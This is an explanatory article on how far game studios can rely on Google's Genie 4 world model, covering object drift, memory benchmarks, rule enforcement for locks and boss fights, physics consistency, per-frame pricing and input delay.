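A studio willing to use Genie 4 still has to find out how far it can rely on what the model shows. A player in the flooded station might pass a red suitcase on a bench, spend half a minute in the ticket office and come back. An engine would keep the suitcase on the bench, but in Genie 4 it is still there only if the model draws it again.

Researchers call it object permanence when something that leaves the player's view is still there, unchanged, when the player looks back. Drift is a broader term for any unintended change in objects or details during a session, including changes to things that stay on screen.

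### How small errors build up

A Genie-style model bases each frame on its own earlier frames. If a station clock comes out slightly rounder in one frame, the model predicts the next frame from the rounder clock, and it has no stored original to check against.

A model can be almost perfect from one frame to the next and still lose a detail within a session. Genie 3 ran at 24 frames a second, or 1,440 a minute. If each frame had a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently changing the clock, the clock would have about a 24 percent chance of lasting one minute and a 6 percent chance of lasting two. Real errors aren't independent like this, and a long stretch of good frames can outweigh one bad one.

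The way many video generators are trained makes it harder to keep a generated world consistent. *R2M-Bench* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that they learn from clips of a fixed length and produce longer videos by continuing from their own output. That output contains small faults that the training footage didn't. A newer training method called self-forcing reduces the decline in longer videos by having the model practise on frames it generated itself.

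Other changes happen suddenly, when a detail drops out of the rolling window. Genie 3 used up to a minute of earlier detail, according to The Decoder, so if a player came back after 70 seconds, it would have had to generate the top of the bench again from scratch. The result would probably look fine to anyone who didn't remember the suitcase. Google hasn't said how long Genie 4's window is.

### Why walking and typing make it worse

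According to Google's page for Genie 4, drift becomes more noticeable when a simulation runs longer, after several complex text edits, or when the user moves around a scene.

Each time the camera turns, part of the station leaves the screen and the return to the original view becomes less exact. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine world models by turning the camera away from a scene and back three times. On average, the accumulated error in the camera's rotation was 43 percent of the commanded turn on the first return, 50 percent on the second and 53 percent on the third. A player who presses the opposite key for the same length of time may therefore end up facing a slightly different way, and the model has to fill in a strip of wall that was never on screen.

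A text edit can hide things without any camera movement. If the designer types "the lights fail", the next frames show a dark platform. If the darkness lasts longer than the window of recent frames, none of those frames show the colour of the bench, and the model has to generate one when the lights come back on.

Edits also add to what the model has to preserve. After "a dog appears", "it starts to snow" and "the guard takes off his coat", every later frame has to match the original station and all three changes. The dog is not in the opening image, so how it looks depends entirely on frames the model has generated since.

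### Errors in Genie 4's own videos

The best-known mistakes come from Google's launch footage. Popular AI collected three that viewers had pointed out on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In the dragon video, a second castle appears as the camera moves. A castle tower changes from square to round in about ten seconds. The motorcyclist in Hong Kong starts out bareheaded but is later wearing a helmet.

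Google's prompts suggest a possible explanation for two of these. The dragon prompt asks for "a huge castle with catapults on its walls", and the model presumably still follows that request after the castle has left the screen, so it might well draw another. The motorcycle prompt gives the female passenger an open-face helmet and the male driver none, and the model may have put the helmet on the wrong person. If so, the text that keeps a scene consistent can also introduce errors.

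Some prompts seem written to prevent this kind of problem. One is for a river with "exactly 2 adorable pink axolotls". It repeats the number near the end and closes with "Do not mix animal species or add legs!" In a game engine, an axolotl's body is defined in a file, so it keeps its four legs unless someone edits that file.

In the tea-table video with the flying mouse, the user typed several edits, steered the mouse with the keyboard and switched between first-person and third-person views. 虎嗅网 reports that the scene stayed consistent throughout. This is favourable evidence, since typed edits and camera changes both ought to cause drift, but it comes from only one short clip.

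Popular AI also points to an early-access video by Tim Simmons of *Theoretically Media*, which covers scale, consistency and the limits of interaction. Google has opened Genie 4 to eligible AI Ultra subscribers, but as of early December nobody appears to have published a review that counts how often its worlds change.

These are all single observations, so they don't establish a failure rate. Google selected and shortened its clips, and viewers on Hacker News had little reason to mention objects that stayed the same.

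### What happened in earlier versions

Older models lost things much sooner. GameNGen, the DOOM model, lost track of enemies within a few seconds after they left the screen, according to heise online.

Project Genie's first version ran on Genie 3, and its worlds also lost consistency over time. According to WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation*, Google said at the 2026 Game Developers Conference that this began after about a minute because of limits on memory. Earlier worlds had stayed consistent for only a few seconds, but accounts differ on which model generated them. TechSpot attributes them to the initial release of Genie 3, while WN Hub attributes them to earlier prototypes.

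WN Hub's version fits better with the few minutes of overall consistency that Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported when Google announced Genie 3. If Google gives two different figures for Genie 4, a studio planning around it should probably use the lower one.

### Leaving and coming back, measured

*WorldMemBench* and *R2M-Bench* show how well other models of the same general kind keep a generated world the same. Neither tested any version of Genie, so there is no comparable score for Genie 4.

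*WorldMemBench* contains 260 cases. In 200 of them, the people, objects or surroundings should stay as they were. The camera follows a set path that leaves the opening view and returns to it, such as a square (forward, right, back and left) or a turn to the left and back. Software compares each return with the opening view on a scale from 0 to 1. If it can't find the person, that return scores zero.

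The other 60 cases each contain an event that should continue while the camera points elsewhere. An AI judge first checks whether the event visibly started, then answers eight yes-or-no questions about what followed. An event that never starts scores zero on all eight.

The table gives three of the scores for five of the nine models.

| Model | Objects look the same | Surroundings look the same | Events continue correctly |
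|---|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.879 | 0.947 | 0.294 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.612 | 0.782 | 0.046 |
| Evoke | 0.710 | 0.762 | 0.706 |
| YUME | 0.531 | 0.682 | 0.775 |
| LingBot-World | 0.448 | 0.728 | 0.808 |

HY-WorldPlay was the best of the nine models on every measure of things that should stay the same, but it started only 31.7 percent of the events. Unstarted events score zero, so its score of 0.294 means it earned about 93 percent of the marks for the events it did start. It lost most of its marks by failing to start events.

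In the flooded station, a model like HY-WorldPlay would probably keep the suitcase on the bench, but the water might never rise. LingBot-World would be more likely to flood the platform and lose the suitcase. Zhou and colleagues cite similar results from two other benchmarks, MBench and STEVO-Bench, where models with strong spatial consistency also tend to keep scenes static. A designer needs both abilities, because when the player comes out of the ticket office, the water should be higher and the suitcase should be unchanged.

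A model that preserves a scene the first time the camera looks away and back may not preserve it the next time. Between the first and third returns, the nine models' average scores fell by 0.229 for the appearance of objects and by 0.217 for people's identity. Scores fell more when the camera looked left and right and then up and down than when it repeated the same turn. Part of the decline comes from cameras that end up pointing the wrong way. But when the researchers kept only cases in which the camera had properly left and returned, the three scores for surroundings still fell by 0.135 to 0.152.

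### When a high score means little

A model can score well for memory if the camera barely leaves its starting point, because the view on return will look like the opening view whether or not the model has preserved anything.

Gu and colleagues designed *R2M-Bench* to remove this advantage. They took 100 scenes and sent the camera along three routes in each: straight out and back, a route with a change of heading, and a longer loop. For every return they calculated a ratio:

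$$\text{NMR} = \frac{s_{\text{return}} - s_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{near}} - s_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{return}}$ is the similarity between the first view of a place and the view on returning to it. For $s_{\text{ordinary}}$, the researchers compared two other frames from the same video, about as far apart in time but with no return between them. For $s_{\text{near}}$, they compared frames only a moment apart. A result of 0 means the return view resembles the first view no more than two frames that far apart in time usually do, and a result of 1 means it matches as well as neighbouring frames do.

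In the slowest videos from a model called DreamX-World-Memo, so little moved that even ordinary pairs scored 0.861 on one measure of scene similarity. Returns scored 0.916, which looks close to perfect but is not much higher, and the ratio was only 0.48.

Across all the tests, DreamX-World-Memo had the highest ratio of the seven video models, at 0.706. HY-WorldPlay followed at 0.485 and Matrix-Game 3.0 at 0.403. SANA-WM had the lowest, at 0.016, so when it returned to a place, the view resembled the original hardly more than it would by chance. Even the strongest models did worse on the longer loop.

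Gu and colleagues also tested WonderWorld, which stores the scene as an explicit 3D model and draws each picture from it. WonderWorld's ratio was 1.510. The ratio can exceed 1 because drawing the same model from the same spot gives almost the same picture, while neighbouring frames differ slightly as the camera moves.

Both benchmarks come from groups with an interest in the results. Many of the *R2M-Bench* researchers belong to Alibaba's DreamX team, which made the winning model, and at least three people behind *WorldMemBench* also worked on LingBot-World, which scored highest on events in that benchmark. The plain version of DreamX-World did poorly at preserving surroundings on *WorldMemBench*. HY-WorldPlay's results look more reliable because neither group built it, and it came first for unchanging content on one benchmark and second overall on the other.

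### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to let the model draw on more of the past. Zhou and colleagues tested this by running LingBot-World-v2 in three ways. The first gave the model only recent frames. The second gave it recent frames plus older ones that showed the part of the scene now in view, within the same size limit. The third gave it the entire history.

| Frames available | Objects look the same | Surroundings look the same | Event ends correctly | Average time per video |
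|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent only | 0.426 | 0.610 | 0.600 | 260 seconds |
| Recent plus matching older frames | 0.531 | 0.687 | 0.675 | 263 seconds |
| Entire history | 0.564 | 0.694 | 0.592 | 322 seconds |

Fetching old frames took about 1 percent more time than using recent frames alone and recovered most of the benefit of a full history. Keeping every frame took 24 percent more time. It preserved objects slightly better but did worse on events, perhaps because a long history contains many frames from before the event. In the station, for example, a minute of frames showing a dry platform could pull the prediction back towards a dry platform.

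None of the three versions was fast enough for live play in this test. The benchmark's videos last roughly 20 to 35 seconds, so even the fastest version took at least seven times a video's length to generate it.

Retrieval has weaknesses that these averages don't show. The system needs the camera's position to find a matching frame, and errors in that position grow with every turn. It can also fetch an outdated frame. If somebody has moved the suitcase from the bench to the ticket office, an older frame still shows it at the bench. The stored frames also take up more space as the session goes on.

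The four highest-scoring video models on *R2M-Bench* all use some form of retrieval. Gu and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove retrieval is the reason for their scores, because the models also differ in size, training and the way they generate video. SANA-WM carries forward a compact running summary of the past, which takes few computing resources because it doesn't have to grow. The same caution applies to its score, because SANA-WM is also the smallest model in the comparison.

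An explicit 3D memory is the most reliable way to keep a place the same when the camera returns to it, as WonderWorld's score of 1.510 on *R2M-Bench* shows. But the system has to work out solid shapes from pictures and correct them whenever something moves, so this approach suits walls and benches better than rising water or a crowd of passengers. The benchmark sends a camera through a scene and back, so the score doesn't measure how well WonderWorld would handle a flood.

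A studio can't add any of these remedies inside Genie 4, because Google controls how the model stores and uses what happened earlier in the world. But the studio can test how well Google's method works.

### A test a studio could run

The designer of the station could test object permanence with the red suitcase. Each session starts from a fixed reference image, so the platform always looks the same. A text edit has a passenger put the suitcase on the nearest bench. The camera faces it for three seconds, turns away, and returns after 10, 30 or 90 seconds. A developer using the API could probably use a program to repeat the same key presses in each session.

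The designer should run 50 sessions for each delay, or 150 in total. Each session should include only one return to the bench, even though making all three in one session would be quicker. Seeing the suitcase after 10 seconds puts it back in the rolling window, so the 30-second return would no longer test a 30-second absence. The time away from the bench adds up to a little under two hours. Some of the 90-second sessions may stop early, since Google promises only around a minute of continuous interaction on its page, and the designer should record how many do.

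The designer should look for details that the text never mentioned, such as a scratch on the lid, the angle of the handle or which end of the bench the suitcase is on. Seeing a red suitcase isn't enough to show that it is the same one, because if the edit is still in force, the model may draw a new one from the words alone, much as the dragon video may have gained its second castle. Two colleagues who don't know how long the delay was could compare pictures from before and after, and mark the suitcase as the same, changed, moved or missing.

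Some runs will fail because the camera doesn't end up facing the bench. *WorldMark* (2026), another test suite for interactive world models, skips a return if the model hasn't followed the camera command, while *WorldMemBench* includes every planned return in its average. For a studio, it is also a failure if a player can't find the way back to the bench, so it makes sense to count these runs separately and report both totals.

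The test also needs a control in which the camera stays on the bench throughout. If the suitcase changes just as often in the control, the cause is mostly ordinary drift rather than the camera turning away.

Comparing failure rates across the delays could help explain how Genie 4 works. If failures are rare at 10 and 30 seconds but common at 90, the suitcase is probably no longer within the model's memory, which would be about a minute long. A steady rise in failures as the delay gets longer would suggest that small errors are building up.

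Fifty runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If the suitcase fails in 5 of 50 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 22 percent. Even after 50 successes in a row, it could be nearly 6 percent. This estimate is precise enough to rule Genie 4 out for a job, but not to promise players that nothing will ever change.

### Where drift does harm

A designer can test the mood of a generated world even if its details change a good deal during the test. If the designer wants to know whether brown water is frightening, it hardly matters that a bench has lost an armrest. Comparing camera positions is also fairly safe, because it takes only seconds and the world has little time to change.

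Drift also does less harm when the player never goes back. On a ski run or a motorcycle ride, the player passes most of the scenery only once, so nobody can tell whether it would have looked the same on a second visit. Drift still matters in things that stay in view, as the motorcyclist's helmet shows. A director making a recording can choose the best of several takes, and a game set in a dream could even use the changes.

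Changes matter more in exploration, because players find their way by landmarks. A player who remembers turning left at the round clock will get lost if the clock is now square, and a designer watching may wrongly conclude that the layout is confusing. Detective games need small details to stay the same until the player notices them. In a horror game, a chair that has moved since the player's last visit is a classic scare, but it works only if the other chairs never move by accident.

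Even a low failure rate becomes a problem when players have to return to places often. If each place had a 2 percent chance of changing between visits, a player who went back to 30 places would have only about a 55 percent chance of finding them all unchanged. Facts the picture doesn't show, such as whether a door is locked, could be wrong even when everything looks right.

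## Whether a designer can fix the rules

The designer of the flooded station might end the game in a pump room. Its door is locked, the key hangs in the ticket office, and a player who gets in can start the pumps and win. For this to work, the door must always open for a player with the key and stay shut for everyone else.

In a game engine, the rule takes a few lines of code, which run when the player presses "use" at the door:

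```
if door.locked and player.has_key:
    door.locked = false
if not door.locked:
    open(door)
```

Only two stored facts matter here: whether the door is locked and whether the player has the key. As Popular AI points out, an engine doesn't have to invent whether a door is still locked when the player returns. An artist can also repaint the door without affecting the lock.

Genie 4 isn't known to store either fact. In Google's interview about earlier versions of Genie, Shlomi Fruchter said the model simulates everything "with no game engine running in the background". At the pump-room door, a model of this kind generates whatever is likely to come next, given the recent frames, the player's key presses and the text prompt. A prompt that says the door is locked makes it more likely to be shut. But doors probably open in most footage of people walking up to them, and the moment when the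 player took the key may no longer be among the recent frames, so the door behaves roughly as doors usually do.

That isn't good enough for a lock. If the door stayed shut on 95 percent of attempts without the key, a player who tried it 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting in. Even at 99.9 percent, 10,000 players who each tried it five times would open it about 50 times between them. A door that stays shut for a player who has the key is worse, because that player has no way to finish the game.

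An early tester of Genie 3 reported that it failed at simple sequences of actions, such as collecting keys, going to a door and unlocking it. A user can type "the door opens" instead, but that skips the puzzle. Google DeepMind (2025) lists as a limitation that the character doesn't necessarily perform prompted events itself.

### What a studio can't do without stored rules

Balancing a game depends on exact numbers, such as how many seconds a player can stay under water. In Genie 4 the designer can type "the player can hold their breath longer", but can't tell how much longer, or whether the next player will get the same amount of time. Scores have the same problem. If a player must bring eight passengers across the footbridge, the game has to count them correctly, and the total shouldn't change when a passenger goes out of sight behind a pillar.

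A tester who gets through the locked door without the key may not be able to repeat it for a programmer, because a diffusion model starts each frame from random noise. A developer with full control of the model could save the noise and replay the session exactly. But the replay wouldn't reveal the cause, which lies somewhere in the network's billions of parameters. The developer could reword the prompt or retrain the model, but either might change how other doors behave.

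Saving a game is simple when the facts are already stored. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026) reports that nobody can resume a Genie 4 session once it has ended. A developer could keep the last frame, start a new session from it, and state in the prompt that the player has the key. This would restore the view of the platform, but not the rooms behind the camera or the exact height of the water.

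In a multiplayer game, the studio would need a shared record outside the separate Genie 4 sessions to keep a door's state the same for every player. It would also have to restrict text edits, since any player could otherwise cheat easily by typing "I already have the key."

Age ratings depend on knowing what is in the game. In the United States, the publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire for the Entertainment Software Rating Board and sends it a video of the most extreme content. A publisher can't film the most extreme content of a world that is generated as people play. The board already tells parents that it doesn't rate online interactions, such as players talking to each other, but it could hardly exempt generated scenes too, because they would be most of the game. A publisher would probably have to show how its filters work and what happens when players try to get around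 them.

### Rules learned from recordings

A model might learn reliable rules from enough recorded gameplay. GameNGen, which simulated DOOM with a neural network in 2024, is the best-known test of this idea.

Valevski and colleagues trained an AI agent to play DOOM and recorded its games, including the clumsy early ones. They then modified Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, to take the player's recent actions instead of text, along with the last 64 frames. They trained it on 70 million examples from the recordings to predict the next frame.

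At first the picture degraded after 20 to 30 frames because small errors built up, even when the player stood still. Adding random noise to the earlier frames during training fixed this by teaching the model to correct errors.

With the correction, the picture still looked convincing after several minutes of play. Raters compared three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play with clips of the real game, and they picked out the real one 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Clips that short can't show whether the game's rules also stayed consistent.

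*World Models* (2026), a survey, says that enemy behaviour, ammunition counts and the flight of projectiles in GameNGen all emerged from gameplay video without explicit rules. It also suggests that realistic game simulation may emerge from training at sufficient scale.

Valevski and colleagues were more cautious. They suspected that the model had learned rules of thumb, such as guessing from the ammunition and health numbers whether the player had already cleared an area. Some of these rules are wrong. For example, if the player keeps shooting at nothing, GameNGen may generate an enemy, because the agent in the recordings usually shot when enemies were there, even though shooting doesn't create enemies in DOOM. A model that learned about locks from recordings could make the same mistake by treating a confident walk towards the door as a sign that the player has the key.

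A perfect copy of DOOM also wouldn't help the station's designer much, because GameNGen learned from a game that people had already programmed. The GameNGen paper lists the lack of an easy way to make new games among the model's main limitations.

In April 2025, Microsoft released a public browser demo of a similar system, based on one level of the 1997 shooter *Quake II*. The model was related to Muse but faster, and it drew on only the previous 0.9 seconds of play. Microsoft acknowledged that the health count wasn't always right and that fights with enemies could go wrong. Players could remove or create an enemy by looking at the floor for a second and then back up. Looking at the sky could move them to another part of the level.

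Austin Walker, a writer and game designer, posted a video of the demo that mostly showed the player stuck in a dark room. Walker objected to the idea that such a model could preserve old games, because much of what makes a game good comes from odd cases that its code produces and nobody planned. A model that copies typical play is likely to lose those cases.

### World models joined to code

Many researchers are no longer waiting for rules to emerge. In July 2026, Li and colleagues found that researchers in this field still used explicit game state mainly to train and evaluate models. Since August, a series of papers has used game state to control what the model draws.

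Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *GameDirector*, show how this works in boss fights. They recorded about 72 hours of play from three games, including *Hollow Knight* and *No Rest for the Wicked*, along with the health, positions and moves of both fighters. Before a fight, the player sets each fighter's health and attack strength and chooses the boss's special moves. The system then repeats a loop:

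1. Every quarter of a second, a small image network checks the last three frames for a hit on either fighter. Another network estimates their distance and direction every five seconds.
2. Ordinary code updates the stored health. It also adds a point to the boss's skill meter for each hit that either fighter lands.
3. A small language model picks the boss's next move from the distance, the direction and a description of each move.
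4. Code checks whether the rules allow the move. A special move needs enough points on the meter and enough time since its last use. Otherwise the boss makes a normal attack.
5. The system turns both fighters' moves into a sentence, and a video model generates the next four frames from it.

The rule for the boss's health is

$$h_{t+1} = \max(0,\; h_t - \alpha\, \hat{a}_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the boss's health, $\alpha$ is the player's attack strength, and $\hat{a}_t$ is 1 if the network has detected a hit and 0 if it hasn't. A boss with 100 health falls after seven detected hits of strength 15. If the designer changes 15 to 20, it falls after five. When health reaches zero, the code overrides every other instruction and has the video model show the fighter dying. In the researchers' examples, changing the starting numbers turned fights that the player had lost into wins, which is what balancing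 requires.

Lin and colleagues compared GameDirector with four other designs, all trained on the same data, on one-minute fights. Two commercial AI models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the results.

| Design | Followed the rules | Boss chose a suitable move |
|---|---|---|
| No stored state, boss behaviour learned from recordings | 25% | 26–28% |
| No stored state, boss follows text commands | 21% | 47–49% |
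| Model predicts the state, boss behaviour learned from recordings | 34% | 27% |
| Model predicts the state, boss follows text commands | 28% | 44–45% |
| GameDirector | 98.5–99.6% | 88–93% |

Having a model predict the health points helped surprisingly little. The large improvement came from calculating them in code. However, the comparison favours GameDirector, because the graded rules, which cover death and the waiting time between special moves, are the ones its code enforces.

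GameDirector also scored 100 percent for keeping its stored numbers correct, but this only means that health always fell when the network detected a hit. The network's accuracy averaged 92.9 percent. If that error rate applied evenly to the 240 checks in a minute of fighting, about 17 would be wrong. The video model still determines whether a sword appears to connect, so a player could see it go through the boss without the health bar changing.

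*AgentGarten* (2026) avoids this weakness by having an engine update the positions and other facts, and a neural network draw the result. The engine never takes a generated frame as input, so drawing errors can't build up in the state. The network might draw the pump-room door slightly open, but a player without the key would still bump into it. A developer can also record a run and redraw it in another style or from another camera, with the same events, which would make bug reports repeatable again. Colours and materials still depend on a reference image and earlier frames, so the door could change from green to blue while staying locked.

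Other designs store the state but let a neural network update it. *Marionette* (2026) predicts 276 numbers that describe the positions and poses of a player character and a monster, then passes them to a conventional renderer. The paper calls neural models "weak at exact bookkeeping over long horizons and at discrete logic", and compares its use of the renderer to a language model's use of a calculator. In *PlayGen2* (2026), a network learns how a whole 3D scene changes, and hand-written rules are optional. In such a system, a designer could look up the state of the pump-room door, but would probably still want to add the rule about the key.

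Fixing the rules makes these systems slower or less flexible. GameDirector runs at 20 frames a second, at a lower resolution than Genie 4, and handles only the fights it was built for. According to *Matrix-Game 4.0*, a system called Streaming Code World Model needs 5.1 seconds on one high-end chip to generate 17 frames, or about three frames a second. A person or a coding agent also has to write the rules, work that generating a world from one sentence was supposed to remove.

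### Gemini as the referee

Google could reply that Genie 4's guiding model, Gemini, can already supply the rules. According to 刘, Google claims that Gemini's planning and checking give the simulated world more reliable cause and effect and multi-step reasoning.

For the pump room, Gemini could keep a record that the player hasn't taken the key, long after the ticket office has left the rolling window. When the player reaches the door, Gemini could prompt Genie 4 to show the handle rattling and the door staying shut. This could work fairly well for rules that have an obvious trigger and can take effect a few seconds late, such as an alarm that sounds after the water reaches the platform.

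Using Gemini to enforce a rule would work less well when the visual evidence is small, hidden or brief. The player's hand may cover the key as they pick it up, or the door may open between two checks and let the player in before Gemini responds. Genie 4 may also fail to follow a correct instruction. If Gemini's reading of the scene, its choice of instruction and Genie 4's picture were each right 97 percent of the time, the rule would hold on only about 91 percent of attempts.

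The record and the picture can also disagree. 雷峰网 describes a record that lists a door as closed while the model draws it open. The system then has to determine whether something opened the door, the record is out of date, or the picture has drifted. A second checker may not help, because it can repeat the same mistake if it relies on the same generated frames. A game engine avoids this problem because it draws the picture from the record.

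GameDirector is the closest measured comparison. Its hit detector was wrong about 7 percent of the time, even though it only had to detect hits in three familiar games. Gemini is much more capable, but it has to recognise whatever a user might type. Google has not published how often Gemini judges a step correctly or how often Genie 4 carries it out.

A developer could measure this for the pump room by running 100 sessions in which the player takes the key and 100 in which the player walks past it, all from the same opening image. If the door opened in 96 of the sessions with the key and 4 of the sessions without it, Genie 4 would have learned a strong tendency but not a rule.

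The developer could also write a small program that stores whether the player has the key and sends Genie 4 the text "the door opens" only if the player has it. The difficulty is detecting when the player takes the key. A "take" button in the program's own interface would record this exactly, but the program has no record of where the player is standing, so the button would work from the far platform too. To prevent that, the program would have to inspect the frames, with the same risk of error as GameDirector.

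### Plausible, accurate and consistent physics

A designer can't set the strength of gravity in Genie 4, just as they can't set the strength of a lock. The physics in Google's launch videos looks plausible, but it would have to match real-world measurements to be accurate.

Falling objects give a simple way to tell the two apart. If air resistance is small, the time to fall from height $h$ is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

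where $g$ is the strength of gravity. An object dropped from four times the height should therefore take twice as long to land. A developer could have Genie 4 drop a ball from a first-floor window and from another four times as high, then count the frames. Nobody would need to know the size of the building in metres. Both falls could look perfectly natural in a video and still fail this test. The tester who tried keys and doors in Genie 3 also found obvious failures in classic psychology experiments on physical intuition, such as towers of blocks.

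Games rarely need accurate physics. In many platform games, the hero can change direction in mid-air, which no real body can do. Players accept this because it works the same way on every jump, so they can learn to rely on it. A designer therefore needs physics to be consistent first, and then adjustable. A world model could be very accurate on average and still make a game unfair if one jump in 50 fell short for no reason the player could see.

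TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren't ready for real-world applications* (2025) recommends dividing the work among a generative model that creates the scene in a standard 3D format, a physics engine that simulates it, and a game engine that keeps track of the objects. This is still the sensible choice for a racing or billiards game.

### Games that need few fixed rules

Some kinds of play don't depend on locks or scores. A player can enjoy exploring a drowned city without winning. In a game set in a dream, the rules can change, and a child who types "now the train is a whale" mostly wants to see that happen.

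Improvised games tend to need some bookkeeping. In tabletop role-playing games, the person running the story makes up much of it on the spot, but the players usually write their health and possessions on paper. A generated adventure could similarly store a short list of facts in code and let the model generate the rest.

People have already played a few things built on world models, though the best known are closer to demonstrations than finished games. Willison (2024) noted that anyone with Chrome could try Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft. Microsoft's *Quake II* demo followed a few months later. Both failed to preserve what was off screen, and did so predictably enough that players could use it to travel. A dream game could make this a mechanic, in which looking at the sky takes the player somewhere else, and it would be one of the few rules that such a model follows reliably.

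Systems that build games partly with code have produced games with stricter rules. *Matrix-Game 4.0* mentions one such system, Mora, which combines a coding agent with a video model and a 3D generator. Its games run in the cloud and include puzzles, physics games and multiplayer games. These genres depend heavily on exact rules, which Mora implements in code.

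## What two minutes cost in money and delay

Once the flooded station exists as grey blocks in an engine, its designer can walk around it all day on an office computer for little more than the price of electricity. Genie 4 runs on Google's computers, and Google charges developers for every frame. Each key press also has to reach a data centre and a new picture has to come back before anything moves on screen.

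Kárník (2026) points out in *To musíte vyzkoušet* that Google's announcement of API access gave no prices. 凤凰网科技 published the prices the next day, citing Google's price list and documentation. Its figures for delay and quotas come from an account of Google's developer guide on the news site Unite.AI.

### How long a session lasts

A Genie 4 session in the API lasts at most 120 seconds. According to 凤凰网科技, Google writes in its documentation that the picture is most coherent, and objects persist best, in the first 45 to 90 seconds. That range includes the minute or so that Google promises on its Genie 4 page. If the designer wants to see the lights fail in the station, it makes sense to type that edit early.

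Two minutes is double the 60-second limit that Google's *Get started with Project Genie* gave for the Project Genie app, though launch reports such as the one by gen-ai.news called it double the limit of Genie 3. Thurrott's *Google’s Project Genie Can Generate Photorealistic Worlds You Can Explore* described Genie 3 itself as able to run for "multiple minutes".

The comparison also went out of date quickly. When Google added Genie 4 to the app on 18 November, it raised the limit for Genie 3 from 60 seconds to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). Subscribers can now spend longer in a Genie 3 world than developers can in a Genie 4 world.

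Users can't resume a finished session, so several short sessions can't replace a long one. Google's help page for the app warns that generating a world again from the same prompts can give a different result. In five two-minute sessions with Genie 4, the designer could get five different stations instead of ten minutes in one.

### The price of a frame

Google charges $17.50 per million tokens for video with stereo sound, and counts each frame as 240 tokens. At 24 frames a second, that gives

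$$240 \times 24 \times \frac{17.50}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.10 \text{ dollars a second}$$

| Length of play | Cost |
|---|---|
| 45 seconds | $4.54 |
| 1 minute | $6.05 |
| 90 seconds | $9.07 |
| 2 minutes, a full session | $12.10 |
| 1 hour | $363 |
| 10 hours | $3,629 |

The last two rows are only multiplication, since no session can run that long.

Text adds very little to the bill. Google charges $1.50 per million tokens for prompts and reference images, so a 150-word description of the station costs a small fraction of a cent. Text output costs $9 per million tokens, so a thousand tokens would add less than a cent.

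Genie 4's price per token is ordinary for Google. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists output from its language models Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon at $15 and $20 per million tokens, and Genie 4's price falls between them. A session is expensive because it uses so many tokens. Two minutes of video take 691,200, as many as a language model would use to write about half a million words of English.

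The figure of 240 tokens per frame may be only a billing unit. The world models that Yi and colleagues examined used several times as many, and Google hasn't said how many Genie 4 uses internally. Google could therefore change the price of a minute by changing how many tokens it bills per frame, without changing the price per token.

Ten cents a second is cheap for AI video. In September 2025 Google cut the price of Veo 3, its ordinary video generator, from 75 cents a second to 40, and charged 15 cents for a faster version. But a film-maker pays once for an eight-second clip and can replay it any number of times, while Genie 4 has to generate new video for as long as someone plays, even when the player is standing still and reading a sign.

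### What a studio would pay

Five designers who each ran 20 full sessions in a day would spend about $1,210, or $242 each, which is roughly what a junior designer on $60,000 a year earns per working day. Twenty sessions give each designer only 40 minutes in the generated world, so the studio would want to know beforehand what questions the designers are trying to answer.

Still, few teams would run that many sessions every day. A designer who spends a morning choosing between brown and green water might need ten, which would cost $121 and could easily save more than that in artists' time. Stopping each session after 45 seconds would cut the team's daily bill from $1,210 to $454, and the team would lose mainly the part when the picture is least reliable.

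Careful testing costs more. The trial with the red suitcase needs 150 sessions, which cost about $800 in total if each lasts ten seconds longer than the camera spends away from the bench. A company can afford that, but it is discouraging for a student or a solo developer, which may be one reason nobody seems to have published such a test yet.

For a finished game, though, ten hours of play would cost the studio about $3,630 per customer. If the game sold for $70 and the studio kept all of it, the sale would cover about eleven and a half minutes of play. After Steam's usual 30 percent cut, it would cover about eight.

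An ordinary single-player game runs on the customer's own console, so another hour of play costs the studio almost nothing. Cloud gaming is a fairer comparison because, as with Genie 4, a company runs the game in a data centre and sends the player video. In 2025, the top plan of Nvidia's GeForce Now cost $20 a month for up to 100 hours, or 20 cents an hour for a subscriber who used them all. An hour of Genie 4 costs about 1,800 times as much. Most subscribers play less and so pay more per hour, but most of the gap remains.

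A studio could instead build the game in an engine and use Genie 4 for a single two-minute dream sequence. That would still cost $12.10 each time somebody played it, or $1.21 million if 100,000 customers each played it once. Recording one good version would cost $12.10 in total, but the recording couldn't respond to the player, so the studio would have to decide how much that interactivity is worth.

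Subscribers use Genie through the app and don't pay by the frame. While the app ran only on Genie 3, using it didn't consume the credits that subscribers spend on Google's other AI tools. This could suit a designer working alone. But at busy times, users had to queue, and once their turn came they had 30 seconds to create their world.

### From key press to picture

Input delay, the time between a key press and its visible effect, is reportedly 0.2 to 0.5 seconds in Genie 4 on a fast connection, or about 5 to 12 frames. Text edits take 1 to 2 seconds, or 24 to 48 frames.

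The delay includes the time it takes for the key press to reach the data centre, for the model to generate the next piece of the world, and for the server to compress the picture and send it back. Some world models also generate frames in groups, so a key press that arrives just after one group has started has to wait for the next. GameDirector generates four frames at a time, which would last a sixth of a second at Genie 4's frame rate. Google hasn't said whether Genie 4 generates frames in groups.

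Developers have long measured input delay in ordinary games. In 2008 the programmer Mick West filmed a controller and a screen together and counted the frames between a button press and the response. In 2019 the technical reviewers at Digital Foundry compared the delay in *Assassin's Creed Odyssey* across several platforms, including Google's now-closed cloud service Stadia.

| Game | Genre | Where it ran | Approximate delay |
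|---|---|---|---|
| *Guitar Hero III* | Music | Console | 50 ms |
| *Ridge Racer 7* | Racing | Console | 67 ms |
| *Assassin's Creed Odyssey* | Open-world action | PC at 60 frames a second | 79 ms |
| *Assassin's Creed Odyssey* | Open-world action | Xbox One X | 145 ms |
| *Assassin's Creed Odyssey* | Open-world action | Stadia | 166 ms |
| *Grand Theft Auto IV* | Open-world action | Console | 167 ms |
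| A Genie 4 world | Any | Google's data centres | 200–500 ms |

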